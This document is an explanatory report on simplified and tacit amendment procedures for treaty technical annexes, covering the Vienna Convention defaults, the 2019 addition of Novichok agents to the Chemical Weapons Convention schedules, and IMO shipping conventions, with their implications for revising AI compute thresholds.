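# Simplified and tacit amendment procedures for the technical annexes of treaties, and their use for AI thresholds

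## How treaties change their technical parts

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Most large treaties have main articles and technical annexes. The main articles set out what the parties promise one another, such as destroying a class of weapon or keeping ships safe. The annexes contain lists, limits, measurements or procedures, such as which chemicals are covered, how many lifeboats a ship needs, or how much of a pollutant is allowed. The promises can stand for decades, but the annexes go out of date much sooner because chemists make new compounds and engineers build faster machines.

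Many treaties therefore allow simplified amendment, which is any procedure that changes part of a treaty without each state having to ratify the change. Ratification is the formal act by which a state binds itself, often after a vote in its parliament. Governments that want international limits on artificial intelligence face the same problem, since such a limit would consist largely of a number or a test that will need revising.

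### Why the detail goes into annexes

In the early 1980s the United Nations asked governments and international organisations whether some treaties should have easier amendment rules, and collected their replies in *Treaty-Amending Procedures*. Australia made the usual argument for easier rules, which is that drafters can put the details that need frequent change in annexes and let a body set up by the treaty change them, avoiding the slow approval procedures in each country's own law. The OECD called simplified amendment "virtually indispensable" for technical treaties.

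Mexico, Spain and Italy were wary. Mexico wanted the procedure to remain an exception, used only for technical annexes. Spain accepted the idea in general but complained that states were abusing it by shortening deadlines and submitting new amendments before earlier ones had taken effect, so that governments could no longer be sure what they had agreed to. Italy thought the proposals assumed a more centralised world than was likely to emerge.

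Some supporters of the idea, including West Germany and Indonesia, had only technical matters in mind. The Council of Europe would allow it only for minor amendments that leave the original commitments substantially unchanged. That condition can be hard to apply, because a number in an annex can be the very thing the states bargained over. The drafters of the Kyoto Protocol (1997), a climate treaty, recognized this and provided two procedures. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, describes both. If consensus fails, the parties can adopt or change any later annex by a three-quarters vote, and an unwilling state can stay out. Changes to Annex A (the greenhouse gases) and Annex B (each industrial country's emission target) require full amendment, and changes to Annex B also require the written consent of the country concerned.

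### What ordinary amendment requires

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets the default rules for amending treaties. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the rules for making a new treaty apply to that agreement, so an amendment has to go through most of the same steps.

Article 40 sets out the steps for amending treaties with many parties. Every contracting state must be notified of the proposal and has the right to take part in deciding what to do about it and in negotiating the text. Adopting the amendment, which means approving its wording, requires the consent of every state involved in the drafting or, at an international conference, two thirds of those present and voting. Adoption does not bind any state, so each must still consent to be bound, normally by ratifying.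 The amendment enters into force, meaning it begins to bind states, once all the negotiating states have consented, unless they have agreed on another rule. Many treaties instead require consent from only a fraction of the parties, typically something like two thirds.

The problem comes from Article 40(4), under which an amendment does not bind a party that has not joined it. Suppose states A and B ratify a change and state C does not. A and B then follow the new text with each other and the old text with C. If D joins the treaty later without declaring a different intention, it is bound by the amended version towards A and B and the unamended one towards C. Article 41 also lets a few parties modify a treaty among themselves, so long as the treaty does not forbid it and the change does not affect the other parties' rights or duties or defeat the treaty's purpose.

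*Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of 691 environmental agreements, illustrates this split with a treaty of six parties, which form fifteen pairs. If two parties don't accept an amendment, the old text still applies to nine of the fifteen pairs, even though two thirds of the parties have accepted the new one.

Having two versions of a treaty in force can be untidy or even absurd. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child agreed to enlarge its expert committee from ten members to eighteen. The amendment entered into force in November 2002, but by the letter of the convention it bound only the states that had accepted it, so the committee would have had eighteen members for those states and ten for the rest. According to the United Nations handbook, the parties avoided this by treating the amendment as binding on everyone. That was sensible for the size of a committee,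 but states would be unlikely to accept the same approach for a limit on their weapons or industries.

All these rules are defaults. Article 40 opens with "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", and Article 11 lets states express consent by ratification, signature and the other familiar acts, "or by any other means if so agreed". Simplified amendment relies on those two phrases. A state that ratifies a treaty containing such a procedure has consented to a way of being bound later. The real disagreement among the governments of the 1980s seems to have been over whether advance consent to changes not yet drafted should count as much as consent to an existing text.

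### Five choices in any simplified procedure

Drafters of a simplified procedure must decide who may propose a change, who assesses it, what majority is needed to adopt it, what a state's silence means, and whether the change binds a state that objected.

Any party can usually propose an amendment. Under a 1958 agreement on motor-vehicle parts, however, only a country that applies a regulation, such as one on headlamps, may propose changes to it.

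Some treaties have a secretariat, an expert committee or a smaller council of states assess proposed changes, while others require no assessment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) gives the head of its organisation 60 days to evaluate a proposed technical change and its Executive Council another 90 to make a recommendation. The council also judges whether the change is technical in the first place, which determines whether the simplified procedure is available.

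In a majority requirement, the group being counted matters more than the fraction. Two thirds of all parties is a much higher bar than two thirds of the delegations present and voting. The United Nations handbook urges drafters to state which they mean.

An amendment procedure can treat a state's silence as consent, as refusal, or as each at different stages. The 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism does both for additions to its annex, which lists other treaties. A proposed addition is adopted unless a third of the parties object within 180 days, so silence counts as consent at this stage. The adopted addition then binds only states that ratify it, and only after twenty-two have done so, so a state that does nothing is not bound.

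Treaties differ in whether a change binds a party that objects to it. Under the Stockholm Convention on long-lived toxic chemicals (2001), a party that cannot accept a new annex can opt out by notifying the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records, within a year. An amendment to the United Nations Charter, by contrast, binds every member once two thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) goes further for changes to agreed control schedules, which it calls adjustments. These bind every party without ratification or any right to opt out.

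*Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental treaties signed up to 2015, found 52 different combinations of rules among 491 procedures, counting only the rules on majorities, silence and objectors. The most common combination for annexes was a majority vote with an opt-out for states that object, which accounts for 53% of the annex procedures. Only 16 of the 491 procedures could bind a state to a change it had opposed unless it left the treaty. Security treaties may well differ, but it would be surprising if they were more willing to bind states without their consent.

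### The terms

Five terms recur in these procedures. The examples all come from a single invented treaty in which fifty states cap the amount of lead in paint.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Adoption without a vote when no state formally objects, which gives each state a veto | The chair asks whether anyone objects to a lower lead limit, one delegate does, and the old limit stays. |
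| Explicit acceptance | A change takes effect only after enough states formally accept it | The meeting adopts the lower limit in March, and nothing happens until the thirty-fourth government sends in its acceptance. |
| Tacit acceptance | An adopted change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object first | Seventeen objections would have stopped the lower limit, only six arrive, and it takes effect on 1 January. |
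| No-objection procedure | A recommendation is approved if no state objects within a set period | The treaty's council recommends the lower limit, ninety days pass without a letter from any government, and the recommendation stands. |
| Opt-out | A state's right to exclude itself from a change that binds the others, by objection, reservation or declaration | Forty-nine states move to the lower limit while the fiftieth, which has a large paint industry, files a notice and keeps the old one. |

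Tacit acceptance and the no-objection procedure are easy to confuse because both treat silence as agreement. Under tacit acceptance, the states have already adopted the change, and usually only a sizeable group of them can stop it. Under a no-objection procedure, they have not yet adopted anything, and a single written objection is enough to block approval by that route, though the matter may then go to a full meeting if the treaty provides for one.

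A decision can be adopted by consensus even if some delegations dislike it, as long as none formally objects. InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties, defines a formal objection as an oral or written statement telling the meeting that a delegation objects to adoption. A delegate who criticizes the decision during the debate but stays silent when the chair asks for objections does not block it.

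### Limits on AI

The limits for AI are either compute thresholds or capability thresholds. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and a compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. This amount is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication. (FLOPS with a capital S often means operations per second, which measures the speed of a machine rather than the size of a job.) A capability threshold is a level of tested ability above which a rule applies, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus.

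Compute thresholds become outdated because developers keep improving their methods, so the same amount of computation yields a more capable model than before. A threshold that covers every dangerous model in one year will be too high to cover equally dangerous ones a few years later.

### One change by three routes

In a hypothetical treaty with ninety parties, an annex requires a government licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Some of the parties want to lower the threshold to 10^25.

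If an amendment needs ratification, a conference meets perhaps a year after the proposal circulates, and two thirds of the delegations adopt the new figure. Then, say, sixty governments have to ratify it, and most will need parliamentary time to change one digit in an exponent. The amendment can stall here without any opposition, simply because no government treats it as a priority. This does happen. According to IMO's *Conventions*, the United Nations shipping agency's account of how its treaties work, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 convention on safety at sea received enough acceptances.

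The number of ratifications an amendment needs can also rise while it is waiting. Where a treaty requires a fraction of the parties to ratify but sets no date for counting them, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, as depositary, counts whoever is a party at the time. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* traces this practice back to at least 1973. If the fraction is two-thirds and a treaty grows from 90 parties to 102, the amendment needs 68 ratifications instead of 60. Delay can also make a new limit out of date before it applies. If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit that took four years to enter into force would be sixteen times too high by then. It would also bind only the states that ratified it, so it would have little effect if the two countries with the largest data centres had not.

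Under tacit acceptance, the parties adopt the same figure by the same two-thirds vote, but it takes effect in eighteen months unless more than a third of them, thirty-one governments, object. A government that does nothing has accepted the change, so opponents have to act early. This is easiest at the vote itself, where a little over a third of the delegations can block the figure. After that, they need thirty-one governments to object in writing. If the treaty also has an opt-out, the two countries with the data centres can each exempt themselves with one letter, which leaves the same gap as under ratification, but sooner.

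An amendment can also stall less visibly, when the new limit becomes binding on a state but its national statute still contains the old limit of 10^26. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its own law to justify not complying, so the state is in breach until its legislature updates the statute. In the meantime, its developers keep following the old limit.

Under consensus, if no delegation objects, a decision can bind every party from a set date without waiting for ratifications. The Rotterdam Convention (1998), on trade in hazardous chemicals, amends its list of covered chemicals this way. When consensus succeeds, it may be the fastest of the three routes, and it leaves one version of the treaty. But a single delegation can block a change for a good technical reason, to win a concession on something else, or without giving any reason, and the majority has no later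 way to override the objection. If one of the ninety states objects to a lower limit, the limit stays at 10^26 for all of them, even though the other eighty-nine wanted it lowered.

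## Adding Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a no-objection procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. If a party objects, the proposal goes to a conference of all the parties, which can still approve it by vote, and the result binds every party. The parties first changed the lists this way in 2019, after someone tried to kill a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent that was not on any of the lists.

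### A general ban and three lists

The convention bans chemical weapons whether or not the chemicals are on its lists. In Article I, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile chemical weapons. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally keep a tank of the same chlorine that would be banned in a bomb. This rule, which specialists call the general-purpose criterion, also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

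Three lists, called schedules, determine only which chemicals inspectors keep track of. They come from the *Annex on Chemicals* of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the convention. The annex states that the schedules are not a definition of chemical weapons.

| Schedule | What belongs on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with a history as weapons, or close relatives of such chemicals, that have little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent |
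| 2 | Toxic chemicals and weapon ingredients that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that ink makers also use |
| 3 | Former weapons and weapon ingredients that industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene, a First World War gas that plastics makers use |

Listing a chemical triggers declaration and inspection requirements, which are strictest for Schedule 1. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a party may do declarable work on Schedule 1 chemicals at one small-scale facility, one facility for protective purposes, and other facilities for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. It must send the OPCW a description of any new facility at least 180 days before work starts there, annual reports on past and planned activities,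 and notice of transfers to other parties. It must also accept inspections.

The duties for the other two schedules fall mainly on industry. For Schedule 2, *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, which India's national authority (NACWC) issues to companies, covers what a plant made, processed or consumed over three calendar years and what it expects to handle next. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), the equivalent guidance from the UK's national authority (UKNA), requires an advance declaration from any site that will make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year.

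A weapon made from an unlisted nerve agent is just as illegal as one made from a listed agent. But a laboratory that makes a small amount of the unlisted agent for defensive research does not have to declare it as Schedule 1 work, and inspectors have no routine reason to visit.

### The procedure in Article XV

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides two ways to change the text. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the parties support one within 30 days. A majority of all parties must vote for the amendment at the conference, with none against, and it takes effect only once every state that voted for it has ratified it. A single state can therefore block an amendment by voting against it, or by voting for it and then not ratifying it.

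Paragraph 4 offers a simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes. All changes to the Annex on Chemicals must use this procedure, so a state cannot insist that adding a particular nerve agent is important enough to need ratification. The drafters excluded a few passages from the procedure, chiefly the rules on challenge inspections, the most intrusive kind, which one party can demand on another's territory at short notice. Unlike the drafters of the Kyoto Protocol, they left the central list open to easy amendment.

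Paragraph 5 sets out the steps:

1. Any party sends the proposed text and supporting information to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's secretariat and promptly circulates them to all parties.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates its consequences for the convention and sends the evaluation to the parties and the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states.
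3. Within 90 days, the Council recommends that the parties adopt or reject the proposal, and explains why. The parties acknowledge receipt within 10 days.
4. The parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt or to reject.
5. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, where every party has a seat, decides the matter at its next session.
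6. The Director-General notifies all parties of the decision.
7. An approved change enters into force for all parties 180 days after that notification, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

The Conference treats a disputed proposal as a "matter of substance". Under Article VIII, it first seeks consensus and, if there is still none after a 24-hour delay, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A state can therefore force a debate by objecting in writing, but it can block the proposal only if more than a third of those voting oppose it.

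An uncontested change should take at most about 360 days, with 90 for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 before entry into force. The Convention's wording leaves some doubt about when the Council's 90 days begin, but the Council finished with both proposals it considered in 2019 within 90 days of their original submission. Some draft AI treaties have since borrowed the 90-day objection period.

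A party that objects to a change and loses the vote cannot opt out, so it has to comply or leave the convention. Such a rule is rare even in environmental treaties and surprising in a treaty about weapons. Part of the explanation may be that adding a chemical to a schedule creates fairly few new obligations for a state. The general ban already forbids the chemical as a weapon, so the new obligations are mostly reporting, inspections and limits on where the state may do research.

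### From Salisbury to a proposal

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain told the Executive Council nine days later that Russia was probably responsible, either deliberately or by losing control of its own materials. Russia rejected the accusation. An OPCW team took samples, and in April independent laboratories confirmed the chemical that Britain had identified. British officials called it a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War, but the OPCW avoided the word. On 30 June a second exposure, in nearby Amesbury, led to the death of Dawn Sturgess.

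According to Alexander Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), Guatemala first suggested using Article XV at a Council meeting on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later, Russia recommended that the Director-General prepare changes to the schedules. But a state must formally propose any change, and none had yet done so. Kelle, then a policy officer at the OPCW, thinks the governments asking for action did not fully appreciate this.

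The scientific evidence was also thin. Rumours about Novichoks had circulated for decades, and in 2008 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, discussed them in a book. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into them in 2011 but could not confirm anything. When the Director-General asked the board about them again in May 2018, it found published structures that contradicted one another and no verifiable data on toxicity, treatment or detection. The Director-General had also asked governments for information. According to Kelle, only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, and it sent papers and patents that politicians had already cited as evidence that Western states might have invented the agents. In July the board nevertheless recommended considering a change to the schedules.

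On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding Novichok agents to the Convention's schedules. This was 226 days after the Salisbury poisoning and about ten years after Mirzayanov's book. The fast procedure had been available the whole time, but it could not start until a government proposed a change. No government seems to have been willing to do so until an attack produced a confirmed sample.

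### Two packages and two objections

The joint proposal would add two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Each family was defined by a template, a molecule with a fixed core and four positions that chemists could fill in different ways. The template allowed carbon groups of up to ten atoms in each position.

Russia submitted a rival package of five groups on 29 November. Two of them used the same cores but allowed only one or two carbon atoms in each position, which came to seven chemicals by Kelle's count. The other three were a single further Novichok, a set of carbamates (a different kind of nerve agent, which had appeared in US Army patents in the 1980s), and 14 chemicals called formaldoximes. The Director-General concluded that the formaldoximes did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

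The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision without opposing it. On 25 February the Council voted down Russia's proposal. Most members could accept four of its five groups, but Russia had submitted all five as a package.

On 9 April, a few days before the objection period for the joint proposal ended, Russia objected to the proposal's approval. Burundi objected the same day to the rejection of Russia's package. Russia had let a consensus pass in the Council, but the no-objection procedure allowed it to object later in writing. An ordinary consensus decision would not have given it this second opportunity.

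Both proposals now had to go to the Conference in November, which gave the two sides a reason to bargain. Russia could not count on defeating the joint proposal there, because in June 2018 the Conference had voted, over the opposition of several states, to empower the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. But that vote had done political damage, so the joint proposal's sponsors had good reason to prefer consensus. The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes how the dispute carried over into the budget and a review conference that could not agree on a final report.

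Two outside experts, Gregory Koblentz and the chemist Stefano Costanzi, had already recommended adopting the joint proposal together with whatever parts of Russia's package could win consensus. They also urged Russia to drop the fifth group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019) summarizes their article.

The governments eventually did much the same. Russia first wanted to merge the proposals into one amendment, but the three sponsors refused. After further talks, it submitted a revised package without the formaldoximes on 24 September. When the Conference opened on 25 November, the CWC Coalition reported that many speakers supported both proposals and none openly opposed them.

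Two days later the Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. It recorded them as separate decisions, in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) for the joint proposal and the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) for Russia's. The secretariat combined the texts into four new entries. The first two were the joint proposal's broader families, which included Russia's first two groups. The third was the single Novichok from Russia's proposal, and the fourth was the carbamates.

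### When the change took effect

Published accounts disagree about the date. Kelle gives 20 June 2020, but the OPCW note he cites (2019) gives 7 June. Counting 180 days from 10 December 2019, when the Director-General notified the parties, also gives 7 June.

| Stage of the joint proposal | Dates | Days taken | Limit in Article XV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission to Director-General's evaluation | 16 October to 14 December 2018 | 59 | 60 |
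| Evaluation to Council recommendation | 14 December 2018 to 14 January 2019 | 31 | 90, counted from submission |
| Recommendation to Russia's objection | 14 January to 9 April 2019 | 85 | 90 |
| Objection to adoption by the Conference | 9 April to 27 November 2019 | 232 | Next session |
| Adoption to notification | 27 November to 10 December 2019 | 13 | None |
| Notification to entry into force | 10 December 2019 to 7 June 2020 | 180 | 180 |
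| Whole procedure | 16 October 2018 to 7 June 2020 | 600 | |

Russia's package entered into force 556 days after its submission. The Director-General evaluated it in 61 days, the Council rejected it on day 88, and Burundi objected to the rejection 43 days later.

Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal would have passed in mid-April 2019 and entered into force around 11 October, so the objection delayed it by about 240 days. Most of that time was spent waiting for the conference, which meets once a year. An objection made in September would have caused a much shorter delay, while one made just after a session could cause a delay of almost a year. To speed up this procedure, a treaty could let the conference hold a special session or vote in writing on a disputed change.

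Article XV also left a gap, because it set a date for a new entry to take effect but no deadline for declaring laboratories already working with the chemical. The OPCW secretariat filled the gap by applying the convention's existing rules for Schedule 1 chemicals and facilities. It distinguished between declared and undeclared facilities, and between current and planned work. A party that planned to continue work at an undeclared laboratory into 2021 had to declare the laboratory by 2 October 2020, the ordinary deadline for reporting work planned for 2021. The first report on past activities would cover only 7 June to the end of 2020.

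### Why Canada has a different date

The official text in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) is marked "In Force for Canada on 5 February 2021", eight months after the change took effect, with no reason given. The government was very unlikely to be claiming an exemption, because Article XV has no provision for a later date for one party and Canada had co-sponsored the proposal. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, dates the entry into force to 7 June 2020 in *Chemical weapons*.

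The most likely explanation is a step in Canada's own approval process. The government announced in Global Affairs Canada's *Government of Canada amends Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2020) that it had presented the changes to Parliament on 10 March 2020 and introduced a bill to update Canadian law. February 2021 may be when it finished its internal formalities for the treaty change. It cannot be when Canadian law was updated, which happened much later.

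Canada's implementing statute contained a copy of the 1997 list, and replacing it took three attempts. The first bill, from March 2020, did not pass. The second died when the government called an election in the summer of 2021, as a member recalled in a debate recorded by openparliament.ca. The third, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2022), received royal assent on 20 June 2024, four years after the new entries began to bind Canada. No party seems to have opposed the substance. The government had separately added the new chemicals to its import control list on 24 June 2022, according to *Notice to Importers No. 1087* from CSCB, a Canadian customs brokers' association.

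The 2024 law deleted the copied list, so Canadian law now relies on the list the OPCW maintains and does not need another bill when that list changes. India's statute also contains a copy of the annex, but it lets the government amend the copy by notice. India's Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers (2020) issued the notice on 12 May, with effect from 7 June, so Indian law changed on the same day as the treaty. The states had agreed to a binding change without ratification, but Canada still had the kind of delay that ratification would have caused, because of how its statute was drafted.

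### The agent used on Alexei Navalny

The new entries were the first change to the schedules since the convention came into force. In August 2020, about ten weeks after they took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with another Novichok. The OPCW's analysis found that the chemical was not on any schedule, although its structure combined features of two of the new entries.

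Kelle takes this as proof that no list of chemicals will ever be complete. In his view, the schedules are useful for verification, and amending them helps inspectors catch up with an agent once someone has identified it. But he argues that protection against new agents has to come from the general ban. He recommended that the parties reaffirm the general-purpose criterion at their review conference in May 2023 and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states. The conference ended without an agreed final document.

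The general ban covered the Navalny poisoning, but enforcing it was harder. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other parties used the convention's clarification procedure to put four questions to Russia. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address the questions. In November, 55 parties repeated the request. When Kelle wrote, they had not requested a challenge inspection, which he thought would deepen the political split and might not establish who was responsible.

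Listing the chemical probably would not have changed this, because a state that makes a nerve agent for assassinations will not declare the laboratory. Listing does more to reveal the legitimate work around an agent, and it gives inspectors a basis for asking about undeclared work they come across. There is some evidence of this effect. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, describing the 2024 edition of the OPCW's reference list, reports that parties had declared 84 of the newly added chemicals by the end of 2023. Unlisted chemicals can also get some technical attention without any treaty change. The OPCW's analytical database, which laboratories use to identify samples, has categories for compounds that are relevant to the convention but on no schedule (OPCW, 2026).

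### Listing families of chemicals

The Navalny case is also relevant to how broadly list entries should be written. Of the two entries that the agent resembled, one covered a family of chemicals and the other a single chemical. Stefano Costanzi's website, Costanzi Research, recommends replacing the single chemical with its whole family, because a chemist can otherwise avoid the list by changing a minor part of the molecule. Whether a wider entry would have covered the Navalny agent depends on how the drafters would have defined it.

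Families can be enormous. Kelle works out the size of the joint proposal's templates from the 879 ways to build a non-ring carbon group of one to ten atoms. Two of the four positions can also hold plain hydrogen, which makes 880 options each. The other two sit on the same nitrogen atom, where their order makes no difference, so they offer 386,760 distinct pairs. The total is

880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹,

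or about 300 billion possible molecules, before counting ring-shaped groups and salts. Nobody could list them one by one, and almost none of them has ever existed.

Russia objected that a family this broad would include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. That is probably true, but including them seems to do little harm, since they have no known commercial use. The objection would be more serious for chemicals that industry needs. A family defined by structure is also harder to apply in practice, because customs officers and other officials usually work from names and registry numbers. Most of them aren't chemists who can compare a structure with a template, and Kelle notes that they would need software that the parties have yet to evaluate and accept.

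An older entry offers some support for the broad approach. Schedule 2 had included a wide family of phosphorus compounds since 1997, and some of the Novichoks that the states proposed in 2018 already fell within it. The convention's lighter reporting rules therefore covered those chemicals more than twenty years before anyone confirmed the use of a Novichok. The 2019 decisions moved them to Schedule 1.

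Costanzi Research also recommends adding another family that Mirzayanov described, and assessing the key ingredients for making Novichoks. The site's table of additions to Schedule 1, last updated in May 2025, still had only the four entries from 2020.

### The 2021 decision on sedating aerosols

The parties can also deal with a new threat by agreeing on what the existing text means. The convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. For years governments disagreed about whether this let police knock people out by spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as powerful anaesthetics. In 2002 Russian forces pumped such an aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Delegates were already discussing the subject at the 2019 Conference that added the Novichoks.

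On 1 December 2021 the Conference decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that it understands the aerosolised use of these chemicals to be inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision narrowed an exception to the general ban without changing any schedule or using Article XV, so it applies to a way of using chemicals, whatever their structure. That suits anaesthetics, because hospitals need them and they would fit badly on a list for chemicals with little or no peaceful use.

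An understanding of this kind is quick because it has no objection period or 180-day wait. But it adds no declarations or inspections, and its legal force is less certain than a new schedule entry's. Under Article XV, an approved change binds all parties, but no equivalent clause covers an interpretation adopted by vote. The Vienna Convention gives special weight to later agreements about a treaty's meaning only when they are "between the parties", so the ten states that voted against the understanding can argue that they never agreed to it.

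## Tacit acceptance in shipping conventions

Governments amend most of the technical rules in the main treaties on ship safety and marine pollution by tacit acceptance, which means that a change adopted by a committee takes effect unless enough governments object. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, devised this procedure in the early 1970s, and new rules now usually take effect within two years. In 2025, governments had difficulty when they tried to use the procedure for a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions.

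### Seven sets of amendments that never took effect

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets standards for ships, including their hulls, fire protection and lifeboats. Its 1960 version required governments to accept amendments explicitly. Under Article IX, reproduced in i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*, an amendment usually needed a recommendation from two thirds of IMO's Maritime Safety Committee and then adoption by two thirds of the IMO Assembly. It took effect twelve months after two thirds of the governments in the convention had accepted it, including two thirds of those on the committee.

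IMO adopted seven sets of amendments to the convention, one each in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969 and 1971 and two in 1973, but none entered into force. The convention had needed only fifteen acceptances to enter into force, including seven from countries with at least a million tons of shipping each. IMO notes that amending a convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force.

Article IX was quite strict with reluctant states. Once two-thirds of the parties had accepted an amendment, it would also bind every government that had stayed silent. Governments could also declare an amendment so important that any party still refusing it a year after it took effect would cease to be a party to the convention. Neither rule ever had any effect, because no amendment reached the two-thirds threshold, and until one did, a government's silence had the same effect as a refusal.

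In 1974 governments gave up on amending the convention and wrote a new one that included all the amendments that had not entered into force. The new convention replaced the old one on 25 May 1980, about fourteen years after IMO adopted the first of those amendments. Since governments were willing to put the same changes into a new treaty, the amendments had probably failed through neglect rather than strong opposition, and tacit acceptance is a good remedy for neglect.

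### Sixteen months under MARPOL

IMO had already written the new procedure into its 1973 convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL. The convention's annexes deal with different kinds of pollution, such as oil, garbage and exhaust gases. Article 16, which South Africa's statute book reproduces in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986), normally works like this for a change to an annex:

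1. A party proposes a change, and IMO's Secretary-General circulates it to all parties and all IMO members at least six months before anyone considers it.
2. The Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC) considers the proposal. Any party can take part, even one that does not belong to IMO.
3. The committee adopts the change by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. If a state has not joined an optional annex, its vote does not count on changes to that annex.
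4. The committee sets a date, at least ten months away, on which the change will count as accepted.
5. The change fails if, before that date, objections arrive from at least a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage (a measure of ships' internal volume).
6. Otherwise the change enters into force six months after the acceptance date.

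An amendment takes at least 16 months from adoption to entry into force, with ten months for acceptance and six more before it takes effect. For example, in October 2016 the committee adopted rules that require ships to report their fuel use. The IMO resolution set the acceptance date at 1 September 2017, so the rules took effect on 1 March 2018. Including the six months of circulation before adoption, the minimum is 22 months.

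In practice the committee discusses most changes twice. IMO lists approval and adoption as separate steps. At one session the committee approves a draft for circulation, and at a later session it adopts the final text. The two-thirds rule applies to adoption.

### Counting states and ships

The tonnage test in step 5 gives extra weight to the countries that register the most ships, because a rule on ship design would achieve little if most of the world's fleet did not follow it. But tonnage is counted for the country whose flag a ship flies, which is often not the country where its owner lives. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register roughly two fifths of the world's tonnage. With a few other large registries, they could stop a change that nearly every other government accepted. The United States registers comparatively few merchant ships, so its objection would add little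 under this test.

The tonnage test cannot help states get an amendment accepted, because objections from a third of the parties would block it even if its supporters had 90% of the world's tonnage.

Individual parties can also opt out of a change that binds the others, as with wildlife listings under CITES. A party can declare that it does not accept the change, or that the change will bind it only with its express approval. It can make the second declaration at any time before the change enters into force, so it can wait to see whether the collective objection succeeds before deciding whether to exempt itself.

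But this exemption has limited effect. Article 16 treats a party that declines a change as a non-party for the purposes of that change, and Article 5 requires the other parties to treat non-parties' ships no more favourably than parties' ships. A ship whose flag state has opted out can therefore still be subject to the new rule in the ports of any country that accepted it. Opting out has even less effect for a state with a lot of seaborne trade but no large merchant fleet, because most of its goods travel on other countries' ships.

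### The same idea in SOLAS

Article VIII of the 1974 safety convention, which acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reproduces, sets out a very similar procedure. The main differences are in the timing and in how states can opt out.

| | MARPOL, Article 16 | SOLAS, Article VIII |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation before the committee considers a change | At least six months | At least six months |
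| Adoption | Two thirds of parties present and voting | Two thirds of parties present and voting, with at least a third of all parties present |
| Period for objections | At least ten months | Two years, or another period of at least one year if two thirds agree |
| Objections that stop the change | At least a third of parties, or parties with at least half the world's tonnage | More than a third of parties, or parties with at least half the world's tonnage |
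| Wait between acceptance and entry into force | Six months | Six months |
| Shortest total after adoption | 16 months | About 18 months |
| Exits for one party | Declare that it does not accept, or that its express approval is necessary | Object, or take a temporary exemption of up to a year, or longer if two thirds agree |
| Where explicit acceptance applies | The main articles, new annexes, and any annex change for which the committee chooses it | The main articles and the first chapter of the annex |

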